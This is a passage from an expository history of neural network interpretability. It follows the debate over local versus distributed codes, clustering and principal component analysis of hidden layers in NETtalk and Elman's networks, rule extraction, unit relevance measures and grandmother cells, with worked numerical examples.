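$$(VR^T)(Rh) = V(R^TR)h = Vh$$

Suppose that unit 1 in the first network responds only to an object's size and unit 2 only to its redness. In the second network, both units respond to mixtures of size and redness, yet the two networks give the same output for every input. Rotating the axes by any other angle would also leave the outputs unchanged. Whether a unit in a linear network has a clear meaning therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, which may come from a person or from random starting weights.

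### What a nonlinearity changes

Now let every hidden unit apply ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. The second network has the same weights as before.

| Sums in first network | First output | Sums in second network | After ReLU | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 7 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 7 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 3 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | (−0.4, 2.2) | (0, 2.2) | 5.72 |

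The networks now give different outputs on the last input, and changing the second network's outgoing weights cannot fix this. It would need weights of about 2.45 and 2.27 to produce 7 and 5 on the correct inputs, but those weights give 3.33 instead of 3 on the middle input.

We can still reorder the units, or double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, without changing what the network computes. But we can no longer replace the units with arbitrary linear combinations of them, which is why the neurons of a nonlinear layer form a privileged basis.

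Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, used the same point against people who treated local and distributed codes as two views of one thing. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, objected that linear algebra does not apply to a network whose units have output thresholds, and that a biologically realistic model needs those thresholds. He added that a rotation could give each concept its own axis only if the concepts were independent, which would keep them few, since a hundred units allow only a hundred independent directions. He also thought the two kinds of code differed radically in what a network could compute with them, regardless of the algebra.

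A privileged basis can be meaningless. The units in a coarse code are on or off, which is about as nonlinear as a unit can be, yet each stands for an arbitrary circle. How strongly the nonlinearity favours the neuron axes also depends on how much the network uses it. The second network goes wrong only when one of its sums is negative. If every hidden unit had a bias of 10 and the inputs stayed as small as these, ReLU would never change a sum, and the layer could be rotated as freely as a linear one once the output's bias cancelled the extra constant. Researchers later measured how strongly image networks favour the neuron axes by rotating those axes.

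### Finer than everyday concepts

Smolensky (1988), in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, allowed units to have meanings, but at a "subconceptual" level, below that of ordinary concepts. On his account, the numerical variables in a connectionist model correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use to describe the task, and those concepts are patterns over many units.

Fine-grained units are compatible with coarse coding because a smaller ingredient of a description can apply to more things. "Has a handle" is only one part of the description of a cup, but it also applies to doors and umbrellas, so a unit for it covers a broader category than a cup unit does. Hinton and colleagues called such ingredients microfeatures.

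In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues dealt with much larger concepts, the schemata that psychologists use to explain how people know what to expect in a restaurant or at a birthday party. In a passage that Clancey quotes in *Computational Memory Architectures*, Rumelhart and colleagues argued that a schema belongs to the network as a whole rather than to one unit or a handful of them.

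The hidden units that people had interpreted by hand give Smolensky's hypothesis mixed support. Unit A of the symmetry detector compares weighted halves of a pattern, which nobody would do consciously. But the family-tree network had a unit for nationality and one for generation, and anyone describing those families would use both words. The hypothesis is also hard to refute by examining one unit at a time, because it allows for units that nobody can name, and even a unit with a familiar name may still count as a microfeature. It is still more hopeful than the rotation argument for anyone trying to read a network, because under it each unit has a meaning to find, even if our vocabulary is a poor guide to it.

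### The case for a few units per concept

Feldman had defended more compact codes since the start of the decade. According to McClelland (1988), a 1981 paper by Feldman and a 1982 paper by Feldman and Dana Ballard introduced the term "connectionist models". By 1986 Feldman was complaining that the term "distributed representation" had lost its usefulness, because people used it for everything from a concept that involves all the units to one that involves two.

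He did not believe in one neuron per concept either, because a brain would run out of neurons. Vision is sensitive to at least six local properties, such as orientation, hue and depth. Ten values of each make a million combinations, and there are about a million points in the visual field to cover. That requires $10^{12}$ neurons, ten times as many as the whole brain has. His remedy was a relative of coarse coding, in which each unit is finely tuned to one property and coarsely to the other five. If ten fine steps reduce to two coarse ones, each point needs

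$$6 \times 10 \times 2^5 = 1{,}920$$

units instead of a million. The total is then about 2 per cent of the brain's neurons.

Feldman concluded that a concept involves overlapping activity in between 3 and 100 units. He did not go further towards distributed codes largely because of the number of connections they would require. If a concept is a pattern over $N$ units and has to connect to $M$ other concepts, it needs $M \times N$ links. A single intermediate unit that stands for the concept reduces this to $N + M$. For a pattern of 100 units with 50 associations, that means 150 links instead of 5,000. The difference matters more for brain areas that are farther apart, because the cortex has far fewer long connections than short ones.

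Feldman also thought that heavily shared codes would fail as soon as a person had to think of two things at once. If "grandmother" and "the White House" are both patterns over all the units of a memory, seeing grandmother at the White House would produce a jumble of the two. Feldman cited a calculation by David Willshaw for a memory in which such interference is random. Such a memory stays reliable only if the number of active units per pattern grows with the logarithm of the total number of units. For a million units, that is about 20, which Feldman found "suspiciously close" to his own estimate.

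Hinton and colleagues proposed a way to keep the patterns for different items from getting mixed up. In their scheme, representing the fact that chimpanzees like onions involves a pattern for chimpanzees in a group of units for whoever does the liking and a pattern for onions in a group for whatever is liked. More generally, they suggested combining each item's pattern with a pattern for its role, so that the same animal has a different code when it likes something than when it is liked. They left open much of how a network would do this. Smolensky (1990) later made the idea precise with tensor products, which multiply every element of one pattern by every element of the other.

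Local codes have trouble with new concepts because a network cannot easily grow a unit with the right connections. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton asks whether a network sets aside a neuron for a big yellow Volkswagen in advance or creates one when it is needed. The 1986 chapter calculated that if a million units each have random connections to ten thousand others, the chance that even one of them is connected to all six units in a given set is one in a million. Feldman accepted that finding a single suitable unit was practically impossible, but calculated that a suitable cluster of about 20 was quite likely to exist. His calculation therefore supports using a few units per concept, but not just one.

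Sharing units between concepts helps a network generalize, an advantage that Feldman conceded in part. When a network with a distributed code learns that chimpanzees like onions, its estimate for gorillas rises too, because the two patterns overlap. A network with separate units for the two species needs an extra mechanism, such as activation that spreads from one to the other. But once activation spreads, activating one concept turns on many units in either kind of network, and Hinton and colleagues admitted that the two kinds were then hard to tell apart. The main difference they saw was that the local version keeps one unit as a "handle" for the concept, which is convenient for attaching a name and for theorists who want to know what the parts stand for.

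Feldman valued that convenience. He wrote that compact systems were easier to understand, and that even the most distributed models of the time used local codes for some of their elements for clarity. Psychologists later defended local codes on other grounds. Hinton and colleagues were less impressed by readability. They wrote that it is easier to think one understands a network after putting in all the connections oneself, but that this understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

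McClelland and Rumelhart's model of word recognition, which uses labelled nodes, offers evidence for both sides. The model is better at identifying letters when they appear in words. This advantage extends to pronounceable non-words, even though they have no nodes of their own, because the nodes for similarly spelled words each contribute a little. James Anderson and Hinton described this in 1981 as a distributed representation of the non-words. Feldman replied that the network only behaves, in this one task, as if it had such a representation, since it has no record of how long a non-word is or how to pronounce it.

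## From single units to whole hidden layers, 1987–1992

Hinton's group and Feldman had argued about which code a network should use. By 1987 researchers could train networks on tasks of a realistic size and examine the codes they learned. Probably the most famous of these networks was NETtalk, Sejnowski's pronunciation network, and its hidden layer didn't fit either side's description very well.

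### A network that reads aloud

English spelling is a good test because it mixes rules with exceptions. The "a" in "gave" and "brave" is long, but the one in "have" is not. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network to choose the sound of one letter at a time, given that letter and the three on either side. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one per letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. The output units stood for features of speech, such as whether a sound is voiced, and each sound was a combination of features.

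On the 1,000 most common English words, a version of NETtalk without hidden units got 82 per cent of the sounds right, while one with 120 hidden units reached 98 per cent. Much of the task therefore needs no hidden units, but they help where a letter's sound depends on a combination of its neighbours.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg then displayed the activations of the 80 hidden units for every letter of every word. On average about 20 per cent of the units, or 16, were highly active for any one input, and most of the others were nearly silent. This put the code between a local one, which would have used only a few units, and the most extreme kind of distributed one, which would have used all of them to some extent. Sixteen is within the range of 3 to 100 units that Feldman had allowed for a concept, though he was counting cells in a brain, not units in a layer of 80.

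A few hidden units were easy to label, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained several networks from different random weights, they could not find units with the same function in different networks.

### Clustering a table of activations

Since most single units had no clear label, they looked at the layer as a whole. There were 79 letter-to-sound correspondences in the training words, such as "c" pronounced like "k". For each one, they averaged every hidden unit's activation, which gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. They then grouped the lists by hierarchical clustering, a method that anyone can carry out on a small table. The activations in this one are invented:

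| Letter and sound | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "a" in "bake" | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| "e" in "Pete" | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| "t" in "test" | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "d" in "deb" | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Begin by calculating the distance between every two rows. For "a" and "e" it is

$$\sqrt{(0.9-0.7)^2 + (0.7-0.9)^2} \approx 0.28$$

The distance between "t" and "d" is also 0.28, and each vowel is at least 0.85 from each consonant. The clustering procedure first joins the closest rows into groups, here "a" with "e" and "t" with "d", and then calculates the distances between groups. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used complete linkage, which defines the distance between two groups as the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other, 0.89 in this example. The procedure keeps joining the closest groups until only one is left. The joins form a tree, and its top branch here divides vowels from consonants.

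NETtalk's tree had the same division at the top, with vowels separate from consonants. Below that, vowels grouped mainly by letter and consonants more by similarity of sound. Three networks with completely different weights produced the same hierarchies, apart from some details. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that anyone looking for the constant properties of a network should look at functional groups of cells, and suspected that the same was true of the cerebral cortex.

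Different units can produce the same tree. Suppose that after another training run, each activation of unit 1 in the small table became one minus its current value. Unit 1 would then be on for consonants instead of vowels, but all the distances would stay the same. Rotating the axes would also preserve the distances. Clustering is therefore a good way to compare networks, but because it ignores which unit does what, it cannot show whether single units have meanings.

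Some of the structure in NETtalk's tree probably came from its designers. The output features describe vowels and consonants in largely different terms, such as height for vowels and "stop" or "fricative" for consonants. A hidden layer that must produce those outputs would likely separate vowels from consonants.

### Word classes and sentences as paths

The networks of Jeffrey Elman, at the University of California, San Diego, are less open to this objection. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) described a network with a simple kind of memory. After each input, the network copies the activations of its hidden units into a set of context units, which feed back into the hidden units along with the next input. The hidden pattern therefore depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one.

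Elman trained such a network to predict the next word in a stream of two- and three-word sentences. Every word had its own input unit, like the people in Hinton's family trees, so the input didn't show which words were alike. He then clustered the hidden patterns for the words. Nouns separated from verbs, and smaller groups formed, such as animate nouns and transitive verbs. The network had learned these classes because a word's class helps predict what kind of word comes next.

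A hidden layer can also record what has happened so far in a sequence. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained an Elman network on strings from a finite-state grammar, a diagram of states joined by arrows that each produce a letter. Using cluster analysis, they found that the hidden patterns encoded whatever information about the path so far was relevant to predicting the next letter, not just the most recent letter.

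In 1991 Elman moved on to sentences with clauses inside them, such as "boys who mary chases feed cats". To predict a plural verb after "chases", the network has to retain information about "boys", even though "mary" is singular and more recent. The network had 70 hidden units in its main layer and 70 context units. Nobody can picture a sentence's path through 70 dimensions, so Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most.

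The table of four sounds can serve for this method too. Subtract each column's average, which is 0.5 for both units, to get the rows (0.4, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4), (−0.2, −0.4) and (−0.4, −0.2). Then calculate the covariance matrix. Each entry on its diagonal is the sum of one column's squares, and the other entries are the sum of the products of the two columns:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.40 & 0.32 \\ 0.32 & 0.40 \end{pmatrix}$$

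The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that it stretches without turning. Multiplying $S$ by (1, 1) gives (0.72, 0.72), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.08, −0.08). The stretching factors are 0.72 and 0.08, so the direction (1, 1) accounts for 0.72/0.80, or 90 per cent, of the variance. To find a row's score along this direction, we scale the direction to length 1, which makes it about (0.71, 0.71), multiply each entry in the row by the matching entry in the direction, and add the results. Both vowels score 0.42 and both consonants −0.42. This single number separates vowels from consonants, but it does not distinguish "a" from "e".

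Elman plotted the hidden pattern after each word along a few components chosen in this way and joined the points, so that each sentence became a path. Sentences with singular and plural subjects followed paths that were separated along one component. A clause inside another clause followed a path similar to that of the outer clause, but slightly displaced. This made it possible to describe a plural subject as a shift of the whole pattern in some direction, without asking which units produced the shift. A few years later, Elman wrote that examining single hidden units in distributed representations typically gives no interpretable information.

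### What the pictures leave out

Stephen Hanson, who had helped with NETtalk's statistics, reviewed this kind of work with David Burr in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1990. They analysed several large networks and argued that connectionist models were distinctive because they let researchers study how learning and representation affect each other. By then the methods for whole layers were an established part of connectionist research, but they could mislead researchers in their own ways.

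John Bullinaria later tested cluster analysis in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, using a network similar to NETtalk with 300 hidden units that pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly. Clustering the average hidden-unit patterns gave a sensible tree, with vowels and consonants in separate groups. But when he clustered individual words, "give" fell among words with a long "i", like "gibe", and "pint" among words with a short one, like "tint", even though the network had learned these exceptions. The distances between the points were all rather similar, so any grouping of them was fragile.

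Exceptions caused the same trouble for principal components. The first three accounted for 9.6, 7.8 and 6.7 per cent of the variance, so a plot of all three would have omitted about three quarters of it. Bullinaria also looked for the single direction in the hidden layer that best separated long from short "i". With 160 examples he found one that separated them perfectly, but he could do equally well after assigning the examples to the two groups at random. With 300 units and only 160 points, there is nearly always some direction that works, so finding one does not show that the network uses it.

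These methods can mislead because they use only activations, not the outgoing weights. Suppose the two units in the small table feed an output unit with weights of 10 and −10. Its summed input is 10 × 0.9 − 10 × 0.7 = 2 for "a", and likewise −2 for "e", 2 for "t" and −2 for "d". The output depends entirely on the difference between the two units' activations. That difference lies along the component that accounts for just 10 per cent of the variance, so a researcher who kept only the largest component would discard all the information that determines the output.

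Contribution analysis, which D. Sanger published in 1989, puts the weights back in. Bullinaria defines the contribution of hidden unit $i$ to output $j$ as

$$C_{ij} = \operatorname{sign}(\text{total}_j)\; w_{ij}\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activation, $w_{ij}$ is its weight to the output, and the total is the output unit's sum, including its threshold. The sign makes a contribution positive whenever it supports the output's answer, whether that answer is on or off. In the example, unit 1 contributes 9 and unit 2 contributes −7 when the input is "a". When the input is "e", the total is negative, so unit 1 contributes −7 and unit 2 contributes 9. Unit 1 is highly active in both cases, but it supports the answer in one and opposes it in the other.

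Contributions bring single units back into the analysis. They show roughly what Lehky and Sejnowski's projective field showed, a unit's effect on the outputs, but separately for each input. They also predict the result of removing a unit. Without unit 1, the sum for "a" falls from 2 to −7 and the answer changes. The drawback is the amount of data, because each unit has a separate number for every pair of input and output. Sanger reduced the data by applying principal component analysis to the contributions instead of the activations.

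### Robinson's case against single units

David Robinson, who studied eye movements at Johns Hopkins, took the argument much further in *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* (1992). He began by pointing out that engineers who use neural networks as controllers don't examine individual hidden units, since these would be "largely uninterpretable", whereas neurophysiologists spend their careers examining individual neurons. He concluded that explaining any real neural network cell by cell was futile, and that we might have to settle for understanding the brain at higher levels of organisation.

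His examples came from one of the simplest control systems in the brain. The eyes move in order to cancel out movements of the head, to follow a moving target, or to jump to a new one. A separate signal for the desired eye velocity exists for each purpose, and the three meet in the brainstem near the neurons that drive the eye muscles. In a shorter paper, Robinson, in *Information Processing to Create Eye Movements*, gave an equation for the firing rate of a neuron in this region:

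$$R = R_0 + r_p E_p + r_v E_v + r_s E_s$$

$R_0$ is a high background rate, and the three $E$ terms are the velocity signals for following a target, compensating for head movements and making the eyes jump. The coefficients vary from neuron to neuron, seemingly at random. When Robinson and Thomas Anastasio trained a network from random weights to do the same job, the same equation described its hidden units.

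An invented pair of neurons shows why the mixture does no harm. If we ignore the background rate, neuron A carries $0.9E_p + 0.1E_v + 0.4E_s$ and neuron B carries $0.1E_p + 0.9E_v + 0.6E_s$. A motor neuron that adds them receives exactly $E_p + E_v + E_s$, the signal it needs. Someone recording from A might take it for a slightly noisy cell for following targets.

Robinson and Anastasio found the same kind of mixing in spatial signals. They trained another network to turn signals from four of the inner ear's balance organs into commands for four eye muscles. Physiologists often asked whether a given neuron worked in the coordinate system of the ear or of the muscles. The hidden units' preferred axes of rotation pointed in many directions and matched neither system, and other researchers found the same in recordings from real neurons. Robinson doubted that it was meaningful to ask which coordinate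 system a neuron used.

He was equally critical of diagrams in which each box performs one function. They are useful for diagnosing disorders, but they don't show what an electrode inside a box would record. So on his account, knowing the function tells us little about the cells, and we cannot work out the function from them.

His evidence is good, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. Four numbers completely describe the response of each neuron in his equation, and no one could describe most units in NETtalk that well. But the neuron has no purpose of its own that a person can name. The system is also close to linear, because the high background rate keeps the neurons away from the point where they fall silent, so the rotation argument applies almost in full. One would expect unreadable units in such a system, so they are weak evidence about networks that rely heavily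 on a nonlinearity.

### The replies

In *Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Theory and Engineering Neural Network*, one of the commentaries printed with Robinson's article, Tsuda (1992) argued that Robinson had given up on single neurons too soon, because a neuron might carry information in the timing of its impulses as well as in their rate. In the visual cortex, the preferred orientation of some cells changes over time, and other cells encode several properties of a stimulus in the shape of their response. Still, Tsuda did not expect one cell to carry very much information this way, and he agreed with Robinson that the complete code belongs to the network.

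Eagleson and Carey (1992) rejected the comparison with brains in their title, *Connectionist networks do not model brain function*. If they were right, a model's unreadable hidden units would not be evidence about neurons in the brain.

Eberhard Fetz, who recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys, had an article in the same issue. He too doubted that single neurons explicitly code quantities such as force or direction. He reported that the more situations researchers test, the fewer cells follow any one quantity consistently. But in *Saving the baby*, his reply to critics, he called single-unit recording essential and denied that the cells' responses were meaningless.

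Fetz and Robinson differed over "rogue" cells, whose activity seems wrong for the job their network does. According to Fetz, Robinson thought that networks succeed despite such cells because cells with appropriate activity outnumber them. Fetz suggested that the inappropriate parts of several rogue cells' activity might cancel, leaving something useful. Recording from one cell at a time can't show which explanation is right, but in a model one can check which other units a rogue unit works with.

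Robinson's best argument for studying hidden units was that a physiologist can only guess at a neuron's function in an animal, but can demonstrate a unit's function in a network model by tracing its connections. He admitted that he knew of no real neural circuit in which anyone had tested such a model, and he called this a roadblock for neurophysiology. Artificial networks don't have this problem because every connection is available, though tracing them all may take an impractical amount of work.

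Robinson (1994) was slightly less gloomy in *Real neural networks in movement control*. He still despaired of explaining most biological control systems through their parts, but conceded that we "more-or-less" understand a few circuits, including the one that compensates for head movements.

### A working network and a theory

In 1991 the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that a network can reproduce how people read words, including their errors, without being a theory of reading. A theory also has to specify which properties of the network matter and how they produce the behaviour. This difficulty applies to whole layers as much as to single units. McCloskey suggested treating networks more like laboratory animals, as simpler systems to study in order to develop a theory.

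*Connectionism Reconsidered* uses an example from arithmetic to show that a model can give the right answers and still be wrong about how people reach them. Pocket calculators multiply by a method based on halving and doubling, which is different from the one children learn at school. For 13 × 11, the method halves 13 repeatedly, dropping remainders, to get 13, 6, 3 and 1, and doubles 11 to get 11, 22, 44 and 88. It then adds the doubled numbers that are paired with odd ones: 11 + 44 + 88 = 143. A schoolchild gets the same answer, but a psychologist who used the calculator as a model of the child would get every step wrong.

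This problem was less pressing with older models, because each part stood for something. The labelled diagram of McClelland and Rumelhart's word-recognition model is already a statement of a theory. *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* says that in a typical connectionist model, neither the units nor the connections correspond to anything known in the domain. Clustering let psychologists use familiar terms again, such as "vowel" and "noun", but for patterns of activity across units rather than for single units. It did not explain how the weights produce those patterns, which an answer to McCloskey's objection would have to do.

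### Why researchers stopped reading units

The claim that most of the field moved away from single units is based on prominent papers like these, not on a count of papers. Network size is the plainest of the reasons on record. NETtalk has 18,629 weights and thresholds, about thirty times as many as Hinton's family-tree network. Seven of its input units are also on at once, so a single weight is not enough to determine a hidden unit's response to an input.

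NETtalk gave researchers two reasons to look beyond single units. Regularities were shared among its units, and the units could not be matched across training runs. The sharing mattered at least as much, but the failure to match was a particular problem for researchers who hoped to learn about people or brains. If a unit's role depends on the random starting weights, it is hard to see what a psychologist could learn from it about reading.

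Some networks were also large on purpose. Bullinaria gave his about ten times as many hidden units as it needed, because he wanted to model dyslexia after brain damage and the network had to get worse gradually as he damaged it. Removing any one unit therefore did almost no harm, which left little reason to study that unit.

Other explanations are conjecture. Researchers may have turned to clustering and principal component analysis because these were standard statistical methods that a computer could apply to a layer of any size, while reading individual units took patience and knowledge of the task. Psychologists may also have preferred results about nouns and clauses to results about individual units. Researchers who wanted a statement of what a network had learned could instead try to extract if-then rules from it.

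Researchers shifted from single units to whole hidden layers while enthusiasm for connectionism was high. Sejnowski and Rosenberg turned to clustering in 1987, and Elman published his word classes in 1990. The general loss of interest in neural networks during the 1990s is therefore a poor explanation for the shift. It may have prolonged the neglect of single units, though, because fewer people were training networks and had reason to check whether the conclusion about NETtalk's units held for other networks.

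## Researchers who went on reading single units, 1988–2016

Some researchers still looked at single hidden units because a doctor or biologist who uses a network may want to know why it gave a particular answer, and clustering its activations does not explain this. From the late 1980s, several groups tried to rewrite trained networks as if-then rules, often by treating each unit as one small decision.

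### Hidden units as if-then rules

This works only if every unit is close to fully on or fully off. A unit then turns on when the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds a threshold, and the task is to find the combinations of inputs that guarantee this.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, use a unit A with four inputs. Three of them, B, C and D, have the same weight, and E has the opposite weight. Let the weights be 2, 2, 2 and −2, and the threshold 3. No single input is enough, because it gives a sum of at most 2. B and C together give 4, but E can bring this down to 2, so the rule must also require E to be off. B, C and D together give 6, which E can lower only to 4, so that rule needs no condition on E. The search ends with four rules:

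| A comes on if | Lowest possible sum |
|---|---|
| B and C are on and E is off | 4 |
| B and D are on and E is off | 4 |
| C and D are on and E is off | 4 |
| B, C and D are on | 4 |

Each input can be in or out of a combination, so a unit with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ combinations. This unit has 16, a unit with 20 inputs has about a million, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Researchers therefore had to limit the search. According to Towell and Shavlik, Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule in 1988 and still extracted more than 400 rules for just one of a network's 23 outputs.

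Towell and Shavlik noticed that long lists of rules often amount to a simple count. The four rules above are equivalent to a single rule that A comes on if at least 3 of the 4 conditions "B on", "C on", "D on" and "E off" hold. They called this an M-of-N rule. The number of ordinary rules it replaces grows quickly with the number of inputs. A unit that comes on when at least 10 of its 20 equally weighted inputs are on takes 184,756 ordinary rules to describe, but only one M-of-N rule.

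To find such rules, their method groups the inputs to a unit by weight and gives every input in a group the group's average weight. It then only has to consider how many inputs in each group are on. In an earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik work through a unit with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Three inputs have weights of about 6.1 and four have weights of about 1.1. One large input and all four small ones give 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is below the threshold, while two large inputs alone give 12.2. The small inputs therefore never make a difference, so the method drops them, and the rule is that any 2 of the 3 large inputs turn the unit on. In a whole network, the method also retrains the thresholds after this simplification, so the rules strictly describe a modified version of the original network.

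A rule that defines one hidden unit in terms of another is still unreadable if nobody can name the second unit. Towell and Shavlik solved this by building the network from rules that experts had already written, with one hidden unit for most of the terms in the rules, and then training it on examples. One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where a gene starts to be copied. The biologists' rules described two binding sites, one about 10 and one about 35 positions before the starting point, but required such exact matches that they fitted none of the 53 promoters in the data. After training, the unit for the second site had a looser definition, and one of the rules extracted from it required only 3 of 5 specified letters to match.

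The labels came from the experts, as they had in McClelland and Rumelhart's word-recognition model, and the method works only if they stay roughly correct during training. Towell and Shavlik found that they usually did. But they warned that when the original rules lack a term that the task requires, training changes an existing unit to represent it, and the unit's label becomes misleading. They did not claim that the method would work on a network that started from random weights.

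They also measured fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the network give the same answer. On a second DNA task, fidelity on the training examples was 93 per cent overall, but it was 95 per cent where the network was right and only 31 per cent where it was wrong. The rules therefore summarised well what the network had learned about DNA but did not account for most of its mistakes, which are often what a user most wants explained.

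Three years later Shavlik and a student, Mark Craven, stopped reading units. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes their algorithm, TREPAN, which treats the network as a black box. It builds a decision tree, a series of questions about the input that ends in an answer. To choose each question, TREPAN generates new inputs that fit the answers so far, runs them through the network and picks the question that best separates the network's outputs. Ordinary tree-building methods run short of examples towards the bottom of the tree, but TREPAN can generate as many as it needs.

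On a heart-disease task, the network was right 84.5 per cent of the time and TREPAN's tree 81.8 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for a standard tree built from the data alone. TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on 94.1 per cent of test cases. Craven and Shavlik pointed out that the method does not require a neural network. This generality is useful, but it means the tree contains no information about hidden units. Two networks with different hidden units but identical answers would produce the same tree, apart from differences due to random sampling.

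### How much a unit matters

Smolensky, who had argued that concepts are patterns over many units, also helped devise one of the first systematic measures of what a single unit contributes. Mozer and Smolensky complained in *Skeletonization* (1989) that anyone who opens up a network sees only "a big pile of goo", and that cluster analysis showed too little about the role of individual units.

Large outgoing weights are an unreliable sign that a unit matters. Their effects may cancel, or the unit may have nearly the same activation on every input, in which case a constant could replace it. Mozer and Smolensky instead defined a unit's relevance as the error its removal would cause:

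$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without unit } i} - E_{\text{with unit } i}$$

Measuring this directly means running all the training examples again for every unit. To save time, they imagined a dial $\alpha_i$ on each unit's output, set to 1 in normal use and to 0 when the unit is gone:

$$o_j = f\left(\sum_i w_{ji}\,\alpha_i\,o_i\right)$$

Backpropagation can calculate how fast the error would change if someone turned each dial slightly. Extending that slope all the way to zero gives an estimate of the relevance:

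$$\hat\rho_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\quad\text{at } \alpha_i = 1$$

The estimate can be far too low with the usual squared error. Suppose an output should be 1 and is 0.99, all of it supplied by one unit. Removing the unit raises the squared error from 0.0001 to 1, so its true relevance is almost 1. But the slope is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02, because the squared error is nearly flat close to the right answer. With the plain difference between output and target as the error, the slope is 0.99, which is exactly how much the error rises when the unit is removed. Mozer and Smolensky therefore used the plain difference to measure relevance, although they trained with the squared error.

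They tested the measure on a network with four inputs whose output should be on when A and B are both on, or when all four inputs are off. One of its two hidden units learned the general rule and the other learned the exception. The rule unit had an average relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With the squared error, the scores were 0.029 and 0.033, which ranked the exception unit higher. Without the exception unit, the network is right in 15 of the 16 cases, and a person can describe it in one sentence.

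Skeletonization alternates between training the network and removing its least relevant unit. Repeating these steps matters because two units may do the same job. Removing either one alone does not hurt performance, so both have a relevance of zero, but once one is gone the other becomes essential. Mozer and Smolensky had expected training to use all the available units, and were somewhat surprised by how often a network could lose a hidden unit and still meet their performance criterion, even before retraining.

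Relevance measures how much a unit matters but not what it represents. They could say what the two units in the example represented only because the task was so small. Researchers studying deep image networks later had the same problem when they removed units one by one.

### Bands in a unit's activations

Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995), in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, looked at each hidden unit's whole range of activation, whereas most methods label a unit by what turns it on. They trained a network to classify logical arguments by type and validity. For each hidden unit, they then plotted one dot per training problem, placed along one axis by the unit's activation on that problem and scattered at random along the other to keep the dots from overlapping.

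The dots fell into distinct bands, and Berkeley and colleagues could interpret almost all the bands by finding what the problems in each had in common. A unit might have one band for each logical connective, for example. Someone who looked only at the problems that activated a unit most would see one band and miss the others. Rumelhart and colleagues had seen a simpler case of this in their network with a single hidden unit, whose four activation levels stood for four inputs.

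The units were of an unusual kind, called value units. A standard unit's activation rises with its summed input, but a value unit's peaks at one particular sum and falls off on both sides, following the bell-shaped curve

$$a = e^{-\pi(s-\mu)^2}$$

where $s$ is the sum and $\mu$ is the sum at the peak. If three connectives produce sums at the peak, 0.5 away from it and 1 away from it, the activations are 1, 0.46 and 0.04, which would appear as three bands. Berkeley's later paper on subsymbols confirms that the method was designed specifically for units of this kind, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary ones. The inputs also helped. Logic problems are built from a few discrete parts, and photographs are not.

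Berkeley concluded that symbols and the "subconceptual" units of Smolensky's theory differ less than people might expect. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* called such conclusions premature. Interpreting every band does not show how the network combines them. Each unit in Hinton and colleagues' coarse code also has an exact meaning, but it takes many units to locate the dot.

### A neuron for Halle Berry

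Psychologists meanwhile argued over which kind of code to build into their models. In *Connectionist modelling in psychology: a localist manifesto*, Page (2000) observed that fully distributed models had become dominant over the previous decade, and argued that researchers underestimated the localist alternative. He defined a localist model as one that has local representations, even if it also has distributed ones. Letters can be patterns over many units, for example, as long as another layer has a unit for each word. This is close to the mixed design that Feldman had defended. A commentary, *Localist network modelling in psychology* (2000), suggested that researchers had lost interest because the models looked too simple and because complex behaviour required structures that somebody had to design by hand.

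The argument changed in 2005, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and his colleagues published recordings from epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains for medical reasons. One cell responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry, even in costume, and to her written name. Another responded to very different pictures of Jennifer Aniston. These cells were far more selective than the face cells Gross had found in monkeys.

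Bowers (2009), in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, used such findings to challenge the claim that the brain codes knowledge in a distributed way. On his definition, a local unit stands for a single familiar thing and plays no direct part in representing any other. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he stressed the word "familiar" and pointed out that nobody had claimed that a brain has single neurons for novel faces or thoughts. His definition also allows a cell to respond weakly to other things. In McClelland and Rumelhart's model, the input TRIP partly activates the node for TRAP, which still stands only for TRAP.

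Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating object knowledge in the brain*, replied that Bowers had too narrow a view of what distributed codes can look like. A distributed code can be sparse, with only a few units active at a time, and its units will then look highly selective. Suppose that each familiar thing activates a random 20 out of 1,000 units. Every unit takes part in 2 per cent of the codes, which is 200 things for a person who knows 10,000. If a researcher shows the person 50 of these things, the proportion of responding units that respond to exactly one is

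$$\frac{50 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{49}}{1 - 0.98^{50}} \approx 0.58$$

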